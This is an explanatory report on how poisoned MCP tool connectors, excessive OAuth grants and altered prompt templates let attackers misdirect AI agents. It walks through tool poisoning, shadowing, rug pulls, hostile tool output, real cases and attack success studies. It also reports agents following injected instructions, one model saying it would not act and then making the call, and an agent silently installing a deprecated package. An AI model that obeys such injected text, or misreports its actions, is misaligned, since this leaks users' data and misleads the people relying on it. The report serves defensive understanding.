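# How poisoned tool connectors, over-permissioned OAuth grants and manipulated prompt templates let AI agents cause damage

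## What are the three weaknesses?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often in many steps, on someone's behalf. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also search a mailbox, change a database record or run a program, using access that a person or a company has given it. This arrangement has three weaknesses. The software that links the agent to an outside system may serve an attacker, the agent's access may be wider than the job requires, and someone may have tampered with the reusable instructions the agent follows.

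In a fictional example, a company that repairs coffee machines runs an AI agent for its support staff. The agent reads the support mailbox, queries a customer database and files tickets for the technicians. A clerk asks it to find Mrs Lindqvist's message about a double charge, check her account and open a ticket.

### One request, step by step

The model only receives and produces text. Ordinary software around it does everything else, including accessing the mailbox and the database.

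The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Here it contains the company's name, a rule against promising refunds and a request to keep tickets short. Nobody types this afresh each time. The software builds it from a prompt template, which is reusable text or code with gaps for such things as the date and the clerk's name. (The term also covers the guidance files that coding agents read and the small programs that turn a conversation into the format a model expects.)

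A tool connector is software that lets an agent read from or act on an outside system. The office agent has three, for mail, customers and tickets. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). This figure gives only a rough idea of how widely MCP is used, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

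Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the clerk has open. It passes text to and from the model, keeps the full conversation and enforces any consent rules. The server is the connector itself, which may run on the clerk's machine or on the internet. For each server, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server.

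Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines the tools, resources and prompts that a server can offer. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a mailbox search. Resources are data that give the model context, such as a price list. Prompts are ready-made templates or instructions, such as standard wording for summarising a complaint. What triggers each of them matters for security. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to servers, the model controls tools and the application controls resources, while a prompt is ordinarily used only when the user picks it.

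The model needs a list of available tools before it can choose one. Each client requests this list from its server, which returns each tool's name, a tool description (text that tells the model what the tool does and when to call it) and a formal specification of its inputs. The host adds all this to the text that the model reads. The Model Context Protocol page on tools correctly defines the description as "human-readable", but the model reads it most often.

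The model reads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the clerk's request, then produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In a sample call from Model Context Protocol, a tool named "search" receives the single argument "otters". The office agent's first call is similar, but its argument is a surname. The model picks the tool based on its reading of the request and the descriptions, without a programmer's rule connecting the word "charge" to the mailbox search. The Model Context Protocol page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, though the protocol does not prescribe a particular way of involving the user.

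The mail system acts on a model's request only with proof of permission, which here comes from an OAuth grant that an administrator gave the agent weeks earlier. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user or administrator permit an application to act on an account without its password. Each grant carries one or more scopes, which are named sets of operations such as reading mail. When the administrator approved the grant, the mail provider issued an access token, a string of characters that the connector sends with every request. It may also have issued a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens when the old ones expire. The mail system checks that the access token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation, but it cannot check what led the agent to make the request. In a sensible design, the token stays in the connector or the host and never enters the model's text, so the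 model can use the authority without holding the credential.

The result comes back as the verbatim text of Mrs Lindqvist's message. The host adds it to the conversation, which grows longer with each round, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then produces a call to the customer database and, once that result is in, a call to the ticket system.

### Instructions and data in one stream

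By the time the agent files the ticket, that text contains sentences written by the company, the developers of three connectors, the clerk and a customer. The model reads them as one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than, say, an email. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat a passage as mere data. Language models lack the separate channel for data that a conventional database has. A programmer can send a database the query and the customer's surname separately, and the database will then never execute the surname, whatever characters it contains.

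Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a fake email from a customer, Mrs Lindqvist, includes a paragraph asking any AI system that handles the mailbox to put other customers' details in the reply. A clerk would find that odd and ignore it. The model may ignore it too, but there is no guarantee, because it reads the email through the same process that makes it follow the clerk's instructions.

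Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects against snooping, since the ticket connector does not automatically receive the contents of the mailbox. It protects less against misdirection, because the host combines context from all its clients, and text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tool. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk belongs to the session as a whole, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A security review of each connector on its own can miss this risk.

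### The confused deputy

Engineers met a version of this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, and kept it in a directory named SYSX. Its users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in its own file, (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in SYSX.

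The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write on that authority alone, which destroyed the billing information.

The story is useful because Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX and some users might have had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of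 a person who lacks it.

Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a user could pass the compiler only a file that he had permission to write. The Model Context Protocol page on tools draws the same distinction for identifiers that let a model refer back to something like a shopping basket. It warns that for servers with logins such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and advises the server to check the caller's authorisation on every call.

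The office agent fits Hardy's pattern closely. It acts under the company's grant while reading text from customers. If a customer's email steers a database query, the database receives a valid token from the company's own agent. The agent is more exposed than the compiler in one respect. Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, because the compiler's code fixed what happened next, whereas someone who misleads an agent can try to influence the whole sequence of actions using ordinary sentences.

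### Where the weaknesses sit on the path

A poisoned connector has a description, output or code designed to serve an attacker. The model receives the description before it chooses a tool, and in a simple host the description is included with every request while the connector is on, even requests that never use the connector. The output arrives later, as a tool result. Suppose an attacker controls the ticket connector and changes its description so that every ticket appears to require the customer's full payment history. When the clerk makes the same request as yesterday, the model now also retrieves that history from the database and writes it into the ticket, which goes to the attacker's software. This works even though the ticket connector has no access to the customer database, because the agent fetches the data with its own valid access and passes it on.

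A manipulated prompt template takes effect even earlier. If someone adds a sentence to the template behind the office agent's system prompt, that sentence has the operator's authority and sits in the part of the text that developers train models to weigh most. It applies to every request from every clerk until somebody removes it, whereas a malicious email affects only the conversations in which the agent reads it. Templates can also come from outside the company. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each message in a server's ready-made prompt has the role "user" or "assistant". When a clerk picks such a prompt, the connector developer's words can therefore reach the model under the same label as the clerk's own.

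Unlike poisoned descriptions and altered templates, which change what the agent tries to do, an excessive grant expands what it can do. For Mrs Lindqvist's ticket, the office agent needs to read only one mailbox. If the administrator instead approved a grant to read, send and delete mail in every mailbox in the company, the agent would be over-permissioned, meaning it would have access that the task does not need. On an ordinary day this would make no visible difference, because the clerk's request would produce the same calls in the same order.

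An over-permissioned grant matters once something misdirects the agent. For example, an injected instruction might tell the agent to forward the finance director's mail to an outside address. If the agent's token covers only reading the support mailbox, the mail system rejects the attempt. With the wide grant, the mail goes out. The grant amplifies the effect of misdirection because the agent's reach (everything it can read, change or send with the access it holds) determines which of its attempted actions succeed. It also amplifies the model's own mistakes, even when there is no attacker.

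Even an agent with only the access it needs can be misdirected into filing false tickets or looking up the wrong customer. Its job requires it to file tickets and look up customers, and OAuth scopes are seldom fine enough to limit it to one customer.

In the cases so far, the harm has passed through the model, but a thief with a stolen access token can bypass it. The most common kind of token works for whoever presents it, so a thief who copies the office agent's token can call the mail system directly. (Some systems tie a token to one client, which makes a copy much less useful.) The system prompt, the model's training and any confirmation box on the clerk's screen can't stop the thief, because the thief's requests never pass through them. The main limits on the damage are then the scope of the grant and how long the token lasts, and a stolen refresh token can extend the thief's access considerably.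 A wide grant, which increases the damage a misdirected agent can do, also gives the thief direct access to every mailbox it covers.

A single component can also combine these weaknesses. A connector contains code as well as text and often handles the access token, so a poisoned one may copy or misuse the token without involving the model. Prompt injection can also happen without a poisoned connector or an altered template, because an ordinary email read through an uncompromised mail connector can carry malicious instructions. In that case too, the agent's permissions determine how much damage is possible.

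In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced a list of ten risk categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software weaknesses. Poisoned connectors belong under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" (ASI04), which, according to Sotiropoulos (2026) in *Agentic Security*, also covers prompts that an agent loads while running. Excessive grants belong under "Identity & Privilege Abuse" (ASI03), which he says includes the confused deputy. When a poisoned description or an altered template changes an agent's goal, that belongs under a separate category, "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01).

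## How does a poisoned tool connector redirect an agent?

An attacker who controls a tool connector can redirect an agent through the connector's text, updates or code. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 types of attack on MCP systems, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats. Many of these entries differ only in the damage done, such as deleting a file instead of reading it, or concern parts of the system other than the connector. Most attacks through a connector rely on five mechanisms: instructions in a tool description, tool shadowing, rug pulls, harmful tool output and malicious code in the server. These differ in what the attacker must control, what the model reads and what the user can notice.

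### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, named this attack "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test on Cursor, a popular coding agent, using a connector with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note, which addition does not need. The tool's description contained instructions to read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in the note. One file held credentials for other connectors, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote machines. When the researchers asked for a sum, Cursor read both files and sent their contents to the connector along with the numbers.

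The attacker needs to control the text of a tool's description and receive the resulting call. The agent fetched the files with its own file-reading tool. The model reads the whole description, including the notes on each input field, which Shen and colleagues point out are also free text that the protocol does not check. The user sees much less. Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the key even in the expanded view, so a user who clicked "approve" thought they were approving an addition.

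A malicious instruction has to be worded to suit where it appears in the conversation. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved malicious instructions from an older test set, where they had appeared in tool results, into tool descriptions. With one small model, Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% for instructions written specifically for descriptions. The researchers argue that a tool result gets attention because it is the newest text in the conversation, whereas a description is one of many and a bare command in it gives the model no clear occasion to act. The effective descriptions specified when to act and gave a plausible reason, such as a security check. This makes them hard to tell apart from honest documentation, which often contains rules about what to do before using a tool.

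### Tool shadowing

Tool shadowing means using one tool's description to change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email connector and a malicious connector that offered a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description contained a false technical rule that the email tool had to send every message to the attacker's address. Cursor then sent its emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the attack did not require the addition tool to run.

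The attacker therefore needs a description in any connector switched on in the same session, but no access to the mail system. The model reads the false rule along with every other description. The user sees a trusted tool doing the job they asked for and an accurate confirmation that the email was sent. The wrong address appears only in the details of the call, which are easy to miss. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four host applications and found that all except Cline, a coding assistant, showed only a short summary by default.

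At the coffee-machine company, a sentence in the ticket connector's description could make the agent send replies meant for Mrs Lindqvist to a stranger, even if nobody filed a ticket that day.

Attackers can also exploit tool names. Li and Gao gave two connectors a tool with the same name and found that Cursor, the host software, always ran the one listed first, even when the model had correctly chosen the other. Guo and colleagues describe a related attack in which the attacker copies a legitimate tool and states in the copy's description that the original is out of date, which leads the model to pick the copy.

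### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a harmful change made to a connector after users have approved it. The attacker must control the connector's updates, either as its original publisher or by taking over someone else's project. The model reads the new description the next time the host fetches it and has no record of the old one. The user usually sees no sign of the change, because many hosts apply the approval to the connector and not to a particular version of its description.

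Li and Gao found that hosts fetch fresh descriptions when they restart, or when a user switches a connector off and on, without checking the new content. A common way of launching local connectors also downloads the newest version on every start if the configuration specifies "latest". An attacker can combine these updates with shadowing. The malicious connector may then be one the user approved months ago, and because the agent never calls it, the activity log shows only trusted tools. Comparing each description with the approved version would expose the change.

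### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team published a worked example of an attack that combines a rug pull with instructions in a tool's description. Microsoft constructed the scenario, which it calls an "attack pattern", and names no affected organisation. It says the techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. The post recommends Microsoft's own security products against each stage.

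A finance team has an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. It uses one connector for the company's list of approved suppliers, another for email, and a third, from an outside provider, to check suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approved the outside connector for live use, but nobody did a separate security review.

In phase one, a developer publishes an update to the bank-details connector. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description that the model reads now contains an extra instruction to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the bank-details check. The text presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud.

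In phase two, the agent picks up the new description automatically. It uses the altered text immediately because this configuration does not ask for fresh approval when a description changes.

In phase three, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the thirty invoices, although the question does not require them, and includes the summary in its request to the connector.

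In phase four, the connector returns a believable confirmation that the bank details are valid and sends the invoice summary to an address the attacker controls, but the analyst sees no sign of a problem in the answer.

None of these steps breaks an access rule. The database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing request goes to a connector the company approved. Microsoft warns that default settings may therefore not raise an alert. The analyst's permissions also limit what the attacker can obtain.

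### Harmful tool output

A connector with an accurate description can still return hostile text. Li and Gao tested this with a tool that deliberately failed and returned an error message listing private information as a missing required input. To fix the error, the model fetched that information and called the tool again. The attacker needs to control only what the tool returns. A reviewer who reads the description beforehand finds nothing wrong, and the hosts in the study did not show users the crafted messages.

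The hostile text can also come from someone with no control over the connector. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) is about the official connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public project and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project, and the researchers posted one containing malicious instructions. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues.

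The agent read the issue, opened the private projects and copied details from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public project, where anyone could read it. The details included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and his plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

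Unlike the adding tool, GitHub's connector was not poisoned. It fetched the issue as its developers intended, so GitHub could not solve the problem by repairing the connector's code. The attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account and a victim whose agent could read private projects and write to public ones in the same session. Shen and colleagues list a very similar GitHub case among real-world incidents. If they mean this one, they overstate the evidence, because Invariant Labs reported a demonstration with no outside victim.

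### Malicious code in the server

An attacker who controls a connector's code can do harm without influencing the model. The connector's description and results look normal to the model, and the user sees a completed task. In 2025, the postmark-mcp connector delivered each email correctly but also sent a copy to a stranger. A connector that runs on the user's computer may also be able to read files there without going through the agent.

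A malicious server can also exploit a flaw in other software. Shen and colleagues describe one in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514), a package that helps host applications connect to servers over the internet. During the OAuth login, a malicious server could supply a crafted web address that made the user's computer run the attacker's commands. By their account, the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developers' installations. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the login software handled the address without passing it to the model.

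Ordinary security tools are better suited to this mechanism than to the others because they can search a program for dangerous operations. A poisoned description is prose, which code scanners are not designed to examine.

### How often do the attacks work?

Wang and colleagues published the first large test in August 2025. They collected 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool description. An attack succeeded if the model tried to call a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious instruction. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. All these models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly as a starting point.

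Attacks that changed one input of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model carry out an unrelated action succeeded less often, at 36.7% when the user asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function and 26.7% when the tool posed as a background process. The researchers suggest that a changed input is harder to spot because the call still matches the request. Models very rarely refused explicitly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Attacks that failed usually did so because the model ignored the instruction.

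In October 2025 Li and Gao tested complete applications instead of models alone. They ran each attack five times on each of ten application-model pairs, combining Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro where the application supported them. By a count of their results, poisoned descriptions succeeded in 113 of 150 runs and crafted error messages in 132. When the attack misused the application's built-in tools, such as those for reading files, poisoned descriptions worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini sometimes flagged the instructions as abnormal but still followed them.

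Tool shadowing also worked with most pairs in the three applications other than Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a message that it could not respond but made the call anyway. Li and Gao ran each pair five times and present their results as proof that the attacks are feasible, without making a wider claim about success rates.

A later comparison found more resistance to these attacks. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (March 2026). They tried four attacks on each: reading sensitive files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were for Cursor and one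 was for Cline.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their design can't fully support that conclusion. Cursor ran a mixture of models under its default settings, while Gemini CLI and Langflow used different models from the rest. Several results were safe because a model refused the instruction, and two were counted as safe because the researchers judged that a text-only terminal could not produce a deceptive clickable link.

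The largest test so far suggests the opposite. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who both work for the monitoring software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, against 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in nine of the frameworks, between 23% and 26%, and the researchers found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of any of the 12. Two other frameworks had lower rates because of features that weren't designed as defences. One of them rejected tools with duplicate names, and its rate was 16.6%.

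These findings are compatible with Huang and colleagues' results. A framework passes text between a connector and a model, while a finished application can add approval dialogs, warnings and instructions. An organisation that builds its agent on a framework may have to add those protections itself.

### Do stronger models resist better?

In the 2025 tests, stronger models often did worse. Wang and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reported a similar pattern among models from 2024 and 2025, with the five most capable carrying out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases. Both studies attribute this to stronger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. A complicated attack may fail on a weaker model because the model can't complete it.

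The best models of 2026 have broken this pattern. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and in 8 of 530 cases (1.5%) against Claude Opus 4.8. At the other extreme, they succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's older Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 also issued 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description, which suggests that it recognised many of the attacks rather than overlooking them. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reported comparable resistance from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. With no added defences, 1 of 43 attacks (2.3%) that used prompt injection from outside sources succeeded against it.

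Capability alone does not explain the improvement. Shaikh and Montaruli report that Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, would identify an attack as prompt injection in its written response and then carry it out. Recognising an attack and declining to act on it seem to be separate skills, and developers may have to train models for both.

Newer models also have trouble with attacks that contain no suspicious wording, where the malicious tool looks suitable and there is no strange instruction to refuse. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined tools that web pages offer to visiting agents, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three of the five conditions that relied on misleading wording, the newer models called the malicious tool less often, with average rates falling from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35%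 to 17%. The other two showed no change. In two further conditions, the attack needed only the tool's presence. The newer models called the tool in 94% of cases in one and 100% in the other, while the older models called it in 100% of cases in both.

Some stronger models now resist attacks much better, but a buyer can't infer this resistance from a model's general ability or release date. The lowest attack success rates also come largely from tests of published techniques, which developers may have used in training.

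### What does a success rate mean in real use?

The researchers measured every rate above with a malicious connector or hostile message already in place, so a rate of 36.5% does not mean that over a third of agents have been compromised. A real attacker must first get the connector installed or the message to the agent, and the tests don't measure how often that happens.

Studies also count different things as success. Wang and colleagues counted a model's attempt to make the malicious call, whether or not it would have caused harm. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools and checked what happened. They recorded 2,113 successes, or 22.9%, which implies about 9,230 usable results out of a planned 9,720. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had sent the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0% it had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1% that server had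 received a secret. That last group is about 256 cases, so counting only verified theft would have lowered the success rate from 22.9% to just under 3%.

Faulty test software can also distort the numbers. The GPT-5.6 Terra result was far below an earlier figure for the same class of model, which *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* attributes to a flawed testing program. In the same study, a small coding model failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks. Such a model would look very secure in a tool-poisoning test because it can't use tools.

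Human approval adds another uncertainty, because a careful user might reject a suspicious call that an automated test would let through, while someone who has approved a hundred harmless calls may approve the next one without reading it. Huang and colleagues found that even applications that displayed every input could require users to scroll sideways to read them in full.

A low success rate can also add up to a high risk, because an agent may read the same poisoned description with every request. If each request carried an independent 1.5% risk, the chance of at least one success in 100 requests would be about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, and the 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 is an average over different scenarios and frameworks, so a few attacks may work often even if others almost never do. An attacker who can test privately against the same model needs to find only one of those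 few. These studies used fixed attacks, so their results do not show how hard it would be to find one.

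## How do poisoned connectors get installed, and how common are they?

An attacker needs a person, a registry or an agent to accept a malicious connector before it can be installed. Users may find a connector in a public registry, receive one in a project's configuration file, or let a coding agent choose one.

### Registries and package managers

A registry is a public catalogue of connectors. Li and Gao name six: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm. npm is much older than MCP and is the main service from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. PyPI does the same for Python. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that connectors distributed through such services have the same well-known security problems as other packages. An attacker can take over an honest developer's account or upload a malicious package.

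Package registries took years to build defences against malicious packages. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm did not require two-factor login for popular packages until 2022, and AI agents' connectors have none of the controls that npm now has. This overstates the gap, because connectors distributed through npm are subject to the same rules as its other packages. But a secure login mostly helps to establish who uploaded a package, and an attacker can still upload a malicious one from their own account.

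OX Security, which sells software security tools, submitted a test server to 11 registries to see how carefully they check what they list. Nine accepted it, the company reported in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* in April 2026. Its companion summary, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, adds that nobody reviewed the submission. The test shows that an attacker can get a connector listed, but not how many people would install an unknown one, and an attacker has good reason to borrow a name that people already know.

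### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. It offered an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was free there. In September 2025 a developer unconnected to Postmark copied the official code and published it on npm under that name. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, describes him as a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

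According to Koi, the first 15 releases worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an extra address in the blind-copy field of every email the connector sent, so a server belonging to the developer received a copy. Koi says the emails at risk included password resets, invoices and internal memos. Neither the model nor a confirmation box could have revealed the extra address, because the connector's code added it after the model called the connector.

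Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version, 1.0.16. The developer did not reply when Koi's researchers asked for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists a later version, 1.0.18, as malware too. In its database entry *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), the security company Snyk advised anyone who had used the package since mid-September to assume exposure, remove it, replace any credentials they had sent through it and search their email logs for the extra address. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

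Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Assuming also that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. Koi calls this a "guestimate", and neither assumption comes from a measurement. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) gives 1,643 downloads for the package's whole life, so the weekly figure was close to the total. Repeated automated downloads also inflate such figures, and some of these downloads may have been of the clean versions. The true number of victims could be well below 300, and none of these accounts names a victim.

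The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean period lasted about two days, far less than the months of good behaviour that Koi warns can come before a tool turns malicious. The short gap would also weaken the explanation in Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* that the 15 clean releases were a way to win over developers who avoid brand-new packages. The package probably owed more of its credibility to Postmark's name and the developer's ordinary-looking profile than to a record of good service.

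### Servers that the publisher runs

Koi could find the added line because anyone can download the connector's code from npm. Outsiders can't inspect a remote server's code this way. The host has only the server's web address, and the publisher can change the program behind it at any time without sending the user an update.

A server's address can also change hands. In September 2026, OX Security examined 15,465 servers listed in three public registries, including the official MCP one, and found 5,095 different hostnames among them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, more than 2% of those hostnames, or at least a hundred, no longer led anywhere. Some were unregistered and for sale. Without breaking into anything, a buyer can answer in place of the original server, and any host still configured to use the address will accept the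 buyer's tool descriptions.

Nearly 16% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including some in Russia and China. This is a problem for a company that must keep its data in a particular country, but a server's location is poor evidence of malice. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) also reports that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces and that some servers were reachable only through consumer tunnels, which connect a program on a private computer to the internet. A company's agent may therefore be sending its queries to someone's laptop.

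### Configuration files and the dispute over local commands

A host keeps its list of connectors in a configuration file. Many coding agents also read such a file from the project folder, so that a team can share the same tools. Anyone who can change that file in a shared repository can therefore propose a connector to every colleague who opens the project. If the connector runs locally, its entry in the file contains the command that starts it, and the host runs that command on the colleague's machine after getting any approval it requires.

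These launch commands were the subject of a public dispute in April 2026. MCP's local transport, STDIO, starts a server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it through "standard input and output". OX Security reported that Anthropic's official development kits run whatever command they receive. The host gets a connection if the command starts a server and an error message if it does something else, but by the time the error appears, the command has already run.

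This is dangerous only when a stranger, rather than the application's developer, can supply the command. OX Security found several products that allowed this. Letta, a platform for building agents, showed users only remote connectors, but its servers also accepted local ones if a logged-in user altered the request. OX used this to run commands on Letta's production machines. LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, accepted such commands without any login, and OX counted more than 915 copies open to the internet. In the coding tool Windsurf, the agent could edit its own connector file, so a malicious web page could use prompt injection to make the agent add an entry, which Windsurf then ran without showing the user the change.

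OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, proposing that developers define a fixed list of permitted commands or, failing that, set an explicit flag to acknowledge the danger. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as saying "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the attack requires the user's explicit permission to change the file. Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the input they pass to the kits, and it later updated its security policy to advise caution with local connectors. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom are not security engineers, could not all be expected to find and fix the same problem separately.

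Anthropic's argument about permission holds in only some of these cases. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Windsurf as vulnerable, but says that only the Windsurf attack needed no action by the user, so users of the other four had some chance to stop it. On Letta and LangFlow, the attacker supplied the command, and the company that owned the server had no chance to refuse. For those products, the relevant reply is the one about developers' responsibility, and the disagreement is over who can most easily prevent a mistake that many developers make.

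A list of permitted commands is also hard to get right. Flowise, another agent-building tool, already allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past this in one step, because one of the permitted programs has an option for running other commands. OX presents this as proof that the fix belongs in the kits. The bypass equally suggests that a list in the kits would have to restrict options as well as program names, which would make it somewhat harder for developers to launch unusual connectors.

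OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count is weak evidence of how many applications let a stranger write the launch command. Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, considers the finding narrower than OX's headline implies, because it concerns launch settings that come from an untrusted source. The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed flaws in ten products, three of which had a fix when it published. In the same report, OX announced new features in its own product that check for this problem.

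### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Anthropic's defence depends on the user's permission, so it matters how long a permission lasts and what it covers. OX tested this in its September study with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Haiku 3.5, a small model that was old by then. A malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file, of the kind developers use to store passwords, and received it without the user being asked again.

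According to OX's summary, Anthropic again responded that the product worked as documented. It said that a user who chooses "always allow" also allows later requests, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is a best-effort aid that nobody should treat as a security boundary. A newer model might have refused the second request, but by Anthropic's own account a company should not count on that, so the result matters even though the model was old.

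Configuration files raise the same problem. If a host records that a user trusted a project but not the exact commands in its configuration file, a colleague's later edit to that file can start a different program under the old approval. The edit arrives with other code changes, so the user has no particular reason to look at it. The host would close this gap by asking for approval again after every change to the file.

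### When the agent picks the package

A developer may ask a coding agent to set up a connector for GitHub without specifying a package. Glow Labs, the research arm of a security company, read transcripts of real coding sessions and reported in November 2026 that agents often choose connectors their maintainers have abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes the results. In the GitHub example, the agent chose an old sample connector from Anthropic over GitHub's own, although the sample's repository has a notice that it will receive no more security updates.

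Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers tell people to stop using. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The study did not measure what share of all installations go wrong.

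Other evidence also makes this explanation plausible. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same habit with other programming tools. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum answers in the training data, while its replacement has only a few months of announcements. Glow Labs saw the pattern in several coding agents and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which also suggests a shared cause.

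Looking up the package first does not reliably help. In one session, the agent checked npm, got a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

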